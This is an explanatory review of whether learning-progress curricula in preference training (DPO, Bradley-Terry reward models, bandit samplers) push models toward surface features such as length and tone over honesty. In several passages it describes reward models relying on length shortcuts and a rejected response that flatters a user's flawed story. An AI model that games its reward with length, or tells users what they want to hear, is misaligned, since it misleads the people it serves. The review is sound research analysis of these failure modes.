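# Learning-progress curricula in preference training: do they favor what is easy to learn over what matters for alignment?

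## Preference training, curricula and the question

Preference training comes after a language model has learned to predict text and, usually, after some training on examples of good answers. Developers gather pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people or other models mark the better response in each pair, and train the language model to produce responses more like the marked ones. They use this stage to shape an assistant's manner, as well as its honesty and its handling of harmful requests.

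Developers can train a model on data in random order or use a curriculum, which is a rule for which data the model sees, when, and how often. A learning-progress curriculum makes these choices during training, giving more time to the data on which the model's loss (the error score that training reduces) is falling fastest. Its appeal is that it can save computing time, since data that the model has already mastered or cannot yet learn from takes as much computing time as data that improves it.

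With preference data, the efficiency of a learning-progress curriculum may have a drawback. Length, formatting and tone are easy to detect, and they often go with the response people preferred. Honesty, harm and fairness are harder to judge. If the loss falls fastest on pairs that differ in length or tone, the curriculum would train mostly on those pairs, and the subtler judgments could get too little training. The question is whether that happens, and under what conditions.

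### Two pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Two invented pairs will serve as examples.

In the length pair, a user asks why bread dough has to rest before baking. Both responses are correct and polite, but one is a sentence long and the other is three paragraphs. The annotator chose the longer one.

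In the honesty pair, a user pastes in a short story and asks whether the ending works. The ending doesn't work because it contradicts the opening scene. Both responses are warm, run to about 150 words, and contain a compliment. The chosen response praises the dialogue, which is good, and points out the contradiction, while the rejected response praises the ending.

One can judge the length pair by counting words, but judging the honesty pair requires reading the story and checking which compliment is true. Length is a surface feature, a property of a response that one can identify without judging its content. The difference in the honesty pair is a value-laden distinction, one that depends on honesty, harm, fairness or something similar.

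To learn from such pairs, developers need a formula that connects a choice to a number. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the probability of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

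The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

A reward model is a network that supplies these scores. It is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and training lowers the loss −log σ(margin), averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 2.13 at a margin of −2, where the model scores the rejected response higher.

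The label records which response won but not why. The loss therefore treats the length pair and the honesty pair the same way, and any property of the text that widens the margin reduces it.

### From scores to a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen copy called the reference model. The penalty keeps the language model's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Mistakes in the scores carry over to the language model. For example, if the reward model scores answers higher for being longer, the language model learns to write longer answers.

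Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the penalized objective. For any reward r, the best possible language model π gives each response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the reference model and Z is a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the awkward term with Z cancels, and what remains is a loss that involves nothing but the language model and its reference:

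DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

The expression inside σ is again a margin. Its two terms are implicit rewards, each measuring how much more likely the model is than the reference model to write the corresponding response.

When training begins, the model and its reference are normally identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same loss, 0.69. A curriculum based on this loss can therefore distinguish the length pair from the honesty pair only by how fast their losses fall.

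The other property, which Rafailov and colleagues point out, is that DPO weights each pair's update by how wrongly the model currently ranks the pair. The weight is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, and 0.88 if the margin falls to −2. Plain DPO therefore already gives larger updates to pairs that the model has not learned. A sampling rule that favors fast-falling losses can counteract this, because a pair on which the model is stuck gets a large weight when sampled but is sampled less often.

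### What a curriculum is, and three kinds

The term "curriculum" has a strict sense and a loose one. In *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020) trace the strict sense to a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. In that sense, a curriculum is a sequence of reweightings of the training data that meets three conditions: the variety of the data grows, no example's weight ever goes down, and the last step uses the whole training set at its natural proportions. The loose sense covers any sequence of reweightings. A strict curriculum must therefore end with the honesty pair at full weight, while a loose one may hardly ever use it. Wang, Chen and Zhu conclude that curricula help, "but not always."

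Work on preference data uses the word for three procedures that people often confuse.

A fixed easy-to-hard curriculum ranks the preference pairs by difficulty once, before training, and presents them in that order. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, did this with pairs of safe and unsafe responses. They had the untrained model answer each prompt and computed how closely its answer resembled each response. A pair counted as easy if the answer was clearly closer to the safe response. Training had three stages of increasing difficulty, and each stage started with its easier pairs and gradually added harder ones. With a fixed order like this, the model still trains on hard honesty pairs, but late in training.

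Filtering by difficulty removes the hard pairs. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a preference dataset in half, trained models on each half, and measured their loss on the half they had not seen. They then ran DPO on only the easiest pairs, which made up 50% of the data for UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. If the honesty pair is among those removed, the model never trains on it. Their full method also sorts the remaining pairs from easy to hard, which is one source of the confusion. But shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mostly from leaving out the hard pairs. The success of filtering is therefore poor evidence for ordering, and even weaker evidence about learning progress.

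Adaptive sampling by learning progress chooses examples as training proceeds instead of ranking them in advance. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) objected to ranking tasks in advance because tasks may vary along several axes of difficulty or have no natural order. They treated the choice of what to train on next as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines whose payouts are unknown and keep changing. Each machine corresponds to a bucket, a group of training examples that the curriculum samples as a unit. After every batch, the algorithm uses one of several progress signals to measure how much the model improved, and it raises the probability of sampling buckets that produced more progress. Every bucket always keeps a small probability of being sampled.

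Learning-progress curricula have been used to train language models. *PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) allocates reinforcement learning across reasoning tasks partly by how fast the reward on each task has been rising, but its rewards come from answers that a program can check rather than from preference pairs.

Adaptive sampling seldom draws the honesty pair while its bucket's loss barely changes, but draws it more often if that loss later starts to fall. Fixed orders and filters have no built-in way to make this adjustment, so fears or reassurances about one procedure may not apply to another.

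### The worry as a chain of claims

The closest thing to a published statement of the worry concerns training without any curriculum. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, found that the DPO loss falls faster on behaviors whose preferred and dispreferred examples lie farther apart in the model's internal representations. They warned that training may neglect behaviors that are harder to tell apart but important. A learning-progress curriculum would add a second push in the same direction, by feeding the model more of whatever it is already learning quickly. For that push to harm alignment, five things have to be true:

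1. The curriculum gives more training to data whose loss is falling fast.
2. In preference data, surface features produce the fastest fall.
3. The pairs that a model learns early are rich in surface features.
4. The early advantage of those features lasts.
5. Value-laden distinctions end up less well learned than they would have been under random sampling.

Each link can fail while the others hold.

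The examples the curriculum favors depend on the data it uses to measure progress. If the sampler measures improvement on a separate set of honesty questions instead of the batch it just used, it is unlikely to keep choosing the length pair.

It is also not obvious that models learn surface features quickly, because length is a weak guide to which response is chosen across the data as a whole. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from open preference datasets in which the longer response is chosen 56% to 63% of the time. A model that used only relative length could at best reduce its average loss from 0.693 to between 0.659 and 0.686. That gain may come quickly, but it is small and soon used up. The possible gain depends heavily on how developers divide the data, because in a bucket where the longer response always wins, the same rule can take the loss nearly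 to zero.

Pairs can also be easy for good reasons, such as when one response is plainly false or dangerous. Researchers also define "easy" differently. Gao and colleagues define it by the training step after which a model ranks the pair correctly and keeps doing so, while Kumar and colleagues use the resemblance described above. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the gap between the ratings the two responses received when the dataset was made, in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. A wide gap means the rater saw a large difference in quality, which could be in honesty as well as polish.

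Lasting advantage is perhaps the least intuitive link, since an adaptive sampler is supposed to move on. Once the model has learned what it can from length, the loss on those pairs flattens and the sampler chooses them less often. An early lead does damage only if training stops too soon, or if reliance on length keeps the model from learning anything else. That second case would be shortcut learning, which *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on reward models, describes as reliance on correlations that hold in the training data but do not match the intended task. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) provide some indirect support for it in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They found that reward models readily applied the longer-is-better rule to new pairs, and tended to get pairs that break the rule right only by memorizing them. Their study used no curriculum, and they offer the connection to curricula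 only as a possibility.

Finally, training less on value-laden pairs does not necessarily make a model's values worse. Some hard pairs are mislabeled, and training on fewer of those may improve the model. Also, if ordinary DPO with random sampling already undertrains on the honesty pair, the curriculum is responsible only for any further undertraining.

No known study tests the five claims together. Nearly all the evidence concerns one claim at a time, so combining them requires inference.

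### What "matters for alignment" means

"What matters for alignment" is too vague to test. A workable definition is behavior on cases absent from training in which surface features and values favor different responses. For the honesty pair, that means making the honest response short and plain and the false compliment long, warm and neatly formatted. Such cases are needed because a model that follows length and a model that follows honesty may rank everyday pairs the same way, differing only when length and honesty conflict.

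*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test for reward models built on this principle. Each prompt, drawn from chat, code, mathematics or safety, has a correct and an incorrect response, and each response is written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. That gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has a richer style than the incorrect one in Easy comparisons, the same style in Normal ones, and a plainer style in Hard ones.

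Their opening example is a question about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy that was wrong only because "entanglement" replaced "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

A reward model that judged by content alone would do equally well on all three splits, but current models fall well short of that. The unmodified nine-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained for *Patterning in Practice* correctly ranked 87.6% of Easy comparisons, 70.6% of Normal ones and 42.4% of Hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 45% to 60% on the Hard split for five other reward models. The same five scored between 20% and 51% on its second test, drawn from human votes in which style and preference conflict.

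These tests are only a partial proxy for values. Most of RM-Bench covers factual, mathematical or programming errors, and its safety questions concern whether a model should refuse. None of these quite matches the honesty pair, where the failure is telling someone what they would like to hear. The scores also don't show what a curriculum contributes, because none of these models was trained under a learning-progress schedule.

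But length and clarity are sometimes part of quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate thorough explanations above brief ones with good reason, and that some users explicitly ask for detail. In the length pair, three paragraphs on resting dough may be the better answer. A surface feature is spurious only when it predicts the label without being the reason for the preference, so the same feature can be spurious in one pair and legitimate in another.

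*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that attempts to remove length bias can reverse it, so that reward models rank short wrong answers above correct ones. A fair test of a curriculum therefore needs some pairs in which the longer response is better and some in which it is not.

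## How a learning-progress curriculum chooses its data

A learning-progress curriculum is designed to give more training to data whose loss is falling fast. Whether it does so depends on how designers measure the fall. Measuring it on the batch just used for training takes less compute than measuring it on a fresh batch, but is known to bias the curriculum toward noisy data.

### Origins in artificial curiosity

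Learning progress was first used as a reward in systems designed to be curious. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller that acts in an environment and a world model, a second network that learns to predict what the environment will do next. An earlier version of the system rewarded the controller whenever the world model predicted wrongly, since an error can mean that there is something left to learn. But the world model can never learn to predict random events, so the controller would keep being rewarded for returning to them.

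Schmidhuber therefore rewarded the expected fall in error instead of the error itself. The controller earned no reward for spending time on things the world model already predicted well or could not learn to predict better. In a simulated world with 100 states and partly random reactions, prediction error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. Schmidhuber also wanted the system to take on easy tasks before hard ones, so the early preference for easy material that causes the worry about preference training was intended.

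Researchers now call the tendency to chase randomness the "noisy TV" problem, after a viewer who keeps watching static because every frame is a surprise. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that learning progress avoids this problem, but that it means progress on an objective the designer chose beforehand, so it is only as good as that choice. In preference training, that objective is the loss on the labels, which a model can lower by favoring longer answers as well as by favoring honest ones.

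Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, adapted the idea for robots that can do several kinds of things. If such a robot compares its current prediction error with its error a moment ago, switching from a hard activity to an easy one looks like progress, even though the robot has learned nothing. Their system therefore splits the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and tracks the error in each region separately. Progress in a region is the fall in its average error, where each average covers about 25 recent predictions. Schmidhuber had compared the error just before and just after a single experience, but chance can easily distort that comparison, so they used averages. A robot on a baby's play mat first spent its time on situations that were easy to learn, then moved to harder ones, and avoided those in which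 it could learn nothing.

These regions are an early version of buckets. The robot's regions form automatically, but in most training curricula developers define the buckets. If developers put length pairs and honesty pairs in the same bucket, the curriculum can only raise or lower the share of both together.

### One round of the algorithm

Graves and colleagues turned learning progress into a bandit procedure for choosing training data. Their 2017 experiments used small LSTMs, a type of network that transformers have largely replaced. Similar bandits now help choose data for language models. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports their use in pre-training, and Yu and colleagues use them in reinforcement learning.

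Each round of the procedure has six steps:

1. **Choose a bucket.** Every bucket k has a weight w(k), and the probability of drawing it is (1 − ε) · exp(w(k)) / Σ exp(w(i)) + ε/N, where N is the number of buckets and the sum runs over all of them. The weights start at zero, so the first draw is uniform.
2. **Train on a batch.** The whole batch comes from the chosen bucket, which makes the next measurement less noisy.
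3. **Measure the gain.** A progress signal scores how much the model improved.
4. **Divide by processing time.** Graves and colleagues used the length of the longest input in the batch as the time.
5. **Rescale.** The algorithm compares the result with a sample of all earlier ones. Anything below the 20th percentile becomes −1, anything above the 80th becomes 1, and values in between fall on a straight line from −1 to 1.
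6. **Update the weights.** A bandit algorithm called Exp3.S uses the rescaled reward to change the drawing probabilities.

In each round, only the bucket just drawn yields a reward. Exp3.S divides that reward by the probability of the draw, multiplies the result by a small step size (0.001 in these experiments), and adds it to the bucket's weight. If a bucket is drawn 5% of the time, its reward is multiplied by 20 each time it is drawn. On average, a bucket's weight therefore changes at a rate that depends on its rewards, not on how often the algorithm draws it. Every bucket also passes some of its weight to the others in each round, which makes it easier for the algorithm to switch when a different bucket becomes the best one.

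The term ε/N in the first step guarantees each bucket a minimum share of the draws. With ε at 0.05, as in the experiments, and 20 buckets, that minimum is 0.25%. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give a theoretical reason for sampling stalled material rarely. They model learning as a search for ever shorter programs that reproduce the data, and prove that the chance of another breakthrough shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one. The minimum share allows for exceptions, such as an honesty bucket that stalls for a while and then starts to improve. At 0.25% of the draws, though, the algorithm may take a long time to detect the improvement.

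The rescaling makes rewards relative. A bucket whose loss is falling slowly can receive a reward of −1 and become less favored, even though the model is learning from it. Rewards are also capped at 1, so a bucket whose loss collapses receives no more than one whose gain is barely in the top fifth.

The probability of drawing from each bucket also changes slowly at the published settings. If one of two buckets always earns a reward of 1 and the other always earns −1, the better bucket's share of the draws rises from 50% to only about 58% after 500 batches, or roughly one pass through 64,000 preference pairs in batches of 128. In a short preference run, a developer would have to raise the step size for the curriculum to differ much from random sampling.

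Dividing by processing time would also work differently on preference pairs. In the experiments by Graves and colleagues, the loss on a sequence was a sum over its tokens (the small pieces into which a model splits text), so the loss could fall further on long sequences. Dividing by length made long and short sequences more comparable. A preference pair has one label and one loss term however long its responses are, so the same division penalizes buckets of long responses. If training lowers the loss by 0.02 on each of two buckets, and the longest response has 200 tokens in the first and 800 in the second, the first bucket gets four times the raw reward of the second.

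This penalty would count against the length pair, which has one long answer, and in favor of the honesty pair. It would count equally against careful answers that need more room. The penalty accounts for the extra computing time that long responses take, but a developer who cares more about what the model learns than how quickly it learns might leave it out.

### What counts as progress

Graves and colleagues compared several progress signals, five of which depend on the loss. In the table, x is the batch used for training, x′ is a second batch used only for measurement, L is the loss, and θ and θ′ are the model's parameters before and after the training step.

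| Signal | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction gain | Fall in loss on the training batch itself | L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′) |
| Gradient prediction gain | Squared size of the gradient on the training batch | ‖∇L(x, θ)‖² |
| Self-prediction gain | Fall in loss on a fresh batch from the same bucket | L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′) |
| Target prediction gain | Fall in loss on a batch from a chosen target bucket | L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′) |
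| Mean prediction gain | Fall in loss on a batch from a bucket picked at random | L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′) |

Prediction gain requires one extra pass through the model to compute the loss again after the update. Gradient prediction gain avoids this extra pass by using the gradient, which shows how much the loss would change with each parameter. The gradient's squared size approximates how far a small training step will lower the loss on that batch. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same loss but the gradients differ, so gradient prediction gain could distinguish the length pair from the honesty pair before either loss has changed.

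The other three signals need a second batch. Target prediction gain seems well suited to someone who cares about honesty, since the target can be a set of honesty questions. Graves and colleagues saw two drawbacks. The signal is noisy, because one batch from one bucket changes the loss on another bucket very little. The model may also be unable to improve on a difficult target at all early in training, so the signal gives little guidance when easier intermediate data would help most.

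The remaining signals, called complexity gains, measure how much information the network's weights have gained. They are based on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to describe the data using the model. Added complexity is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model, so a network's complexity should grow most on data with patterns that generalize.

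Variational complexity gain measures this growth as a change in KL divergence between the network's current distribution over weights and a reference distribution. A gradient-based version takes less computation. Both require training that maintains a probability distribution over every weight, which preference training normally does not. A simpler version, L2 gain, tracks the sum of the squared weights.

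### Why prediction gain favors noisy buckets

Prediction gain measures how much a model improves on the examples it has just trained on, and the model can improve on those by memorizing them. Graves and colleagues worked out how large the resulting error is.

Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on a batch x, let ḡ be the average gradient over the whole bucket, and let a be the step size of training. One training step changes the parameters from θ to θ − a·g(x). If the step is small, the loss on any batch x′ then falls by approximately

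a · g(x) · g(x′)

where the second dot is the dot product of the two gradients. The product is large when the two batches push the parameters in the same direction, and negative when they push in opposite directions.

For self-prediction gain, x and x′ are independent draws from the same bucket. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

expected self-prediction gain = a‖ḡ‖²

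This is also the true expected progress on the bucket, so self-prediction gain has no bias. For prediction gain, x′ is the same batch as x, and the fall in loss is a‖g(x)‖². The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which gives

expected prediction gain = a‖ḡ‖² + a·V

where V is the variance of the gradient, the average of ‖g(x) − ḡ‖². (The last line of the published derivation leaves out the factor a before the variance, but the earlier steps require it.) If the model is making equal progress on two buckets, prediction gain gives the higher score to the one with the more variable gradients.

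Suppose DPO is just starting and an annotator labeled one bucket by flipping a coin. The gradients of different pairs cancel out on average, so ḡ is zero, the model has nothing general to learn, and self-prediction gain averages zero. But each training step still lowers the loss on the batch it used, so prediction gain is always positive, and a sampler that uses it may keep choosing this bucket.

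Averaging over a batch of B independent pairs reduces the bias by making the variance term B times smaller relative to true progress. Self-prediction gain removes the bias altogether, but it is noisier because it depends on two random batches instead of one. The developer therefore has to choose between some bias and more noise.

In preference data, this bias might favor value-laden pairs. If annotators disagree more about honesty than about length, the gradients in an honesty bucket will point in more varied directions, and prediction gain will overstate the bucket's progress. The model would then train on more honesty pairs, but part of that training would go into memorizing inconsistent labels. This is an inference from the formula, and gradient variance also depends on other factors, such as how varied the prompts are.

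A study of speech recognition offers some evidence that the two signals behave differently. In *A Bandit Approach to Curriculum Generation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuznetsova, Kumar and Tyers (2021) trained a system on recordings in Tatar, a Turkic language, sorted into five buckets by how noisy they were. With a bandit algorithm called UCB1, the system trained on noisier recordings first under prediction gain and went from clean to noisy under self-prediction gain, which fits the derivation. With Exp3, a close relative of the algorithm Graves and colleagues used, they saw no such pattern. The final error rates for all four combinations of signal and algorithm were within about 1.5 percentage points of one another.

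Signals based on the size of an update have a similar weakness in reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues warn that these signals can put too much weight on tasks whose scores vary widely but are not improving.

### Three experiments

Graves and colleagues tested their signals on three sets of tasks, repeating each run from ten random starting points. They compared the results with those of uniform sampling, which draws from every bucket equally often.

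The first set tested whether the signals would favor structure over noise. The researchers fitted simple statistical models to the King James Bible, each of which predicted the next character from a fixed number of preceding ones, from 0 to 10. Each model then generated a million characters of text. Text from the simplest model was close to random, while text from the most complex was the most structured and predictable. Most of the complexity-gain signals quickly came to favor the most structured text. The loss-based signals did so more slowly and less consistently, and at first they tended to favor text from the simpler models.

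That early focus on simple text matches the first step of the worry, since a model learns which letters are common before it learns longer patterns. But as the gains from simple text ran out, the signals shifted toward data with more to learn.

In the second experiment, called repeat copy, the network received a sequence of random bits and had to output it a given number of times. The sequence length and the number of repeats each ranged from 1 to 13, which made 169 buckets, and the target was the hardest combination. Networks trained only on the target learned nothing. Networks trained with prediction gain, self-prediction gain or target prediction gain reached a low loss on the target somewhat faster than those trained with uniform sampling, especially early on. Networks trained with the gradient version of variational complexity gain got there in about half the time uniform sampling took.

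Under that last signal, the network trained first on short sequences with many repeats, then on long sequences with few repeats. Its loss also fell substantially on many buckets it rarely trained on. A bucket can therefore improve with little training if it requires the same skill as the buckets that receive more.

Gradient prediction gain did much worse than uniform sampling on this task, and Graves and colleagues blamed bias in the approximation. The signal may do better elsewhere. *Automatic Curriculum Learning with Gradient Reward Signals* (Campbell and Yoon, 2023) used the size of the gradient to choose starting positions for simulated robots. This sped up learning in two of three environments, and nothing they tried produced much learning in the third. They compared it only with training without a curriculum, so their results do not show whether another signal would have worked better.

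The third experiment used bAbI, 20 artificial question-answering tasks that test simple reasoning. The researchers generated a million short stories for each task and counted a task as complete when the network got fewer than 5% of its questions wrong. Prediction gain clearly beat uniform sampling in speed and the number of tasks completed. Self-prediction gain had a smaller advantage, and the other loss-based signals did about as well as uniform sampling or worse.

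The order in which the network trained on the tasks is more relevant than the totals to the worry that these curricula favor easy material. Path finding, which requires working out a route from a description of where places lie, is one of the harder bAbI tasks. The prediction-gain curriculum concentrated on it until the network had solved it. The curriculum also moved in order from questions that depend on one fact to questions that depend on three, although the algorithm was given no information about which were harder. A network can make rapid progress on a hard task once it has begun to learn how to solve it, and a learning-progress curriculum then gives that task more time than random sampling would.

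In bAbI and repeat copy, a program generated the examples and every answer was correct, so prediction gain's bias toward noisy buckets had little effect. This may be why it did better than the unbiased signal. Human preference labels contain errors and disagreements, so the ranking of the two signals could reverse on preference data.

### Uniform sampling is a strong baseline

Graves and colleagues were surprised by how well uniform sampling did. They guessed that the buckets on which the network is improving fastest dominate the gradients anyway, so uniform sampling already contains a hidden curriculum. It still wastes some batches on buckets from which the network learns little.

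They did not test this guess, though it fits Im and Li's finding that plain DPO learns the most distinguishable behaviors first. If the guess is right, a learning-progress curriculum adds less new bias than its sampling probabilities suggest. Random sampling, however, keeps the honesty pairs at their full share of the batches even while they contribute little, so they are already there when the model becomes able to learn from them. The curriculum gives most of that share to other data until its measurements change.

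Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, developed a similar method at the same time and also found uniform sampling "surprisingly efficient". They scored each task by the absolute slope of its learning curve, so tasks on which the model was getting worse also received more training. Under the signals of Graves and colleagues, forgetting raises a bucket's score only indirectly, because its higher loss leaves more room for the next batch to reduce it. The two groups disagreed about the bandit algorithm. Matiisen and colleagues got poor results from Exp3-type algorithms, which allow for rewards that change arbitrarily, whereas learning curves usually change smoothly.

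Their method worked best where skills build on each other. In the video game Minecraft, an agent trained only on a four-room maze made no progress, but an agent whose curriculum began with a single room learned to solve it. They state that this approach assumes the final task includes the elements of the earlier ones. The maze fits that assumption because crossing four rooms includes crossing one. Judging which compliment is true doesn't include preferring the longer response, so early practice on length pairs may not prepare a model for honesty pairs in the same way.

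The advantage over random choice can disappear on ordinary language tasks. In *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning*, Glover and Hokamp (2019) trained the language model BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Exp3.S with prediction gain did not do significantly better than picking tasks at random. In early experiments, they had noticed that higher prediction gain did not reliably coincide with a lower average loss across tasks, so they switched to a different reward. It was zero if a task's loss had not fallen since its last batch. Otherwise, the worse the model still was at the task, the larger the reward. Combined with sampling probabilities that they optimized on data from earlier runs, this reward gave results close to those from training a separate model for each task.

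The closest experimental parallel to the worry that these curricula favor what is easy to learn over what matters is *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which trained agents in a game where some tasks were learnable but pointless. The game was Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as collecting wood, with 90 "boring" variations, such as collecting wood several times, and 1,023 impossible tasks. A learning-progress curriculum sampled boring tasks more often whenever the agent's success on them changed, and the agent learned 9 of the 15 interesting tasks. When a language model identified the boring tasks and the researchers cut their sampling weights to a thousandth, the agent learned 14.

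So the distraction did hurt performance, but uniform sampling still did much worse than either method, learning only 3 interesting tasks. Much of that gap is probably because uniform sampling spent most of its time on impossible tasks, which made up 91% of the pool. Preference datasets are unlikely to contain such a large share of unlearnable examples, so a curriculum would save less wasted training there, while the risk of distraction would remain.

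### Where to measure progress

Graves and colleagues concluded that progress is best judged locally, on the batch the model has just used. Later work on machine translation partly contradicts this. Kreutzer, Vilar and Sokolov (2021), in *Bandits Don't Follow Rules*, used Exp3 to choose among kinds of training text and measured the gain on either the training batch or a separate batch with an equal mix of all kinds. They report that the separate batch worked better, because a high loss on training data can come from noise as well as from something left to learn.

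Measuring prediction gain on the balanced batch rather than the training batch appears to make only a modest difference to scores. On text from five domains, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 40.56 with prediction gain on the balanced batch, 40.26 with prediction gain on the training batch, and 39.42 with ordinary shuffled training. On another task, which mixed naturally written text with translated text, prediction gain on the training batch scored slightly higher, at 27.66 against 27.39.

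With the balanced batch, the curriculum soon stopped drawing much from two of the five domains, information technology and the Koran, yet the model translated both better than it did with shuffled training. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that these texts may be structurally simple, in which case the model needed few examples of them. Honesty pairs are not simple in that sense, so the result may not hold for them. Even so, it means that sampling counts alone cannot show that a curriculum has harmed a neglected bucket.

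A theoretical result helps explain when it pays to train on clean but less relevant data. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning*, studied linear regression with several tasks, one of which is the target. If a learner trains on N examples from task t, its error on the target is at most roughly

Δ² + dσ²/N

where Δ is the distance between the correct parameters for task t and those for the target, d is the number of parameters, and σ² is the noise in the labels of task t. They proved that, up to a constant factor, no mixture of tasks guarantees a better result than training on the single task with the lowest total.

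With few examples, the noise term dominates, so a clean bucket can be a better choice than a noisy one even if it is somewhat off target. As examples accumulate, the noise averages out but the distance stays the same, so the relevant bucket becomes the better choice. Preference training is far from linear regression, but the trade-off resembles the one between the length pair, whose label is easy to predict from the text, and the honesty pair, whose label is noisier but closer to what the developer wants. Favoring clean data could therefore be sensible early in training but a mistake if it continued.

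Xu and Tewari also consider a learner with two available tasks, one identical to the target and one not, and no examples from the target. They show that no algorithm can then tell which task to train on, however much data it has from both. A preference curriculum that uses prediction gain or self-prediction gain has much the same problem, because both measure progress only within the bucket the model has trained on. To find out which bucket improves honesty, the curriculum needs a set of honesty examples with labels the developer trusts.

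## Which features are learned first

A learning-progress curriculum favors length and tone only if the loss falls fastest on pairs that differ in them. Most evidence on which features networks learn fastest comes from image classifiers and artificial data. Im and Li's experiments come closest to preference training, but they compare opinions only with other opinions.

### Simplicity bias

Networks often fit their training data in a simple way even when a more complex way would work as well or better. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and many consider it a cause of shortcut learning.

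In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs when it uses only that feature. They built artificial datasets in which every feature could predict the label perfectly. In one dataset with 50 features, one feature needed a single cut-off to separate the two classes, while each of the other 49 needed four.

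"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" tested which features a trained network used by shuffling features between test examples, which destroys any link between a feature and the label. The data had one simple feature and 49 more complex ones. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling the other 49 did not change it. The result was the same with images that showed a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or truck, where the network used only the digit.

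In another dataset, the networks relied on the simple feature even though noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the complex features still allowed 100%.

Length predicts the preferred response much less reliably than that across preference data as a whole, so the experiment better matches a bucket in which the longer response always wins.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which features networks use when several predict the label equally well. For example, all the training images in a class shared the same color, shape and size, so a network could use any of these cues to classify them all correctly. The test images then mixed the cues, so that each answer showed which one the network had used. On images of geometric shapes, all three types of network used color far more than any other cue. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most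 on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although no single cue dominated.

This order was largely the same across network types and random starting points. Scimeca and colleagues explain it by the length of each cue's shortest description, because many more settings of a network's weights correspond to using a cue with a short description. When they left out the most used cue, the networks relied on the next one, which was size for the shapes and gender for the faces. If preference data behaves similarly, removing differences in response length might lead a model to rely on formatting or tone instead of honesty.

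### Availability and predictivity

A feature can be easy for a network to use without being a good guide to the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

In one study, researchers generated data with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was equally or less predictive. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, which is like repeating it many times in the input or widening its range of values. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the shortcut. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature.

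Hermann and colleagues measured this reliance against that of a statistically optimal classifier, which would also make some use of the shortcut because the two features were correlated. By this measure, linear models were nearly unbiased. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias, and deeper networks had a stronger one.

In a version with images, each feature was the color of an object, and availability was the object's size. The image network ResNet-18 relied on the larger object even when its color was the less predictive of the two. Style may have a similar advantage in preference data, since length, formatting and tone affect a whole response, while a false compliment may take up a single clause. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reward models turn the mild imbalance in favor of longer responses into a strong correlation between length and score.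 Availability could explain why the models rely on length more than its predictivity warrants, though other explanations are possible.

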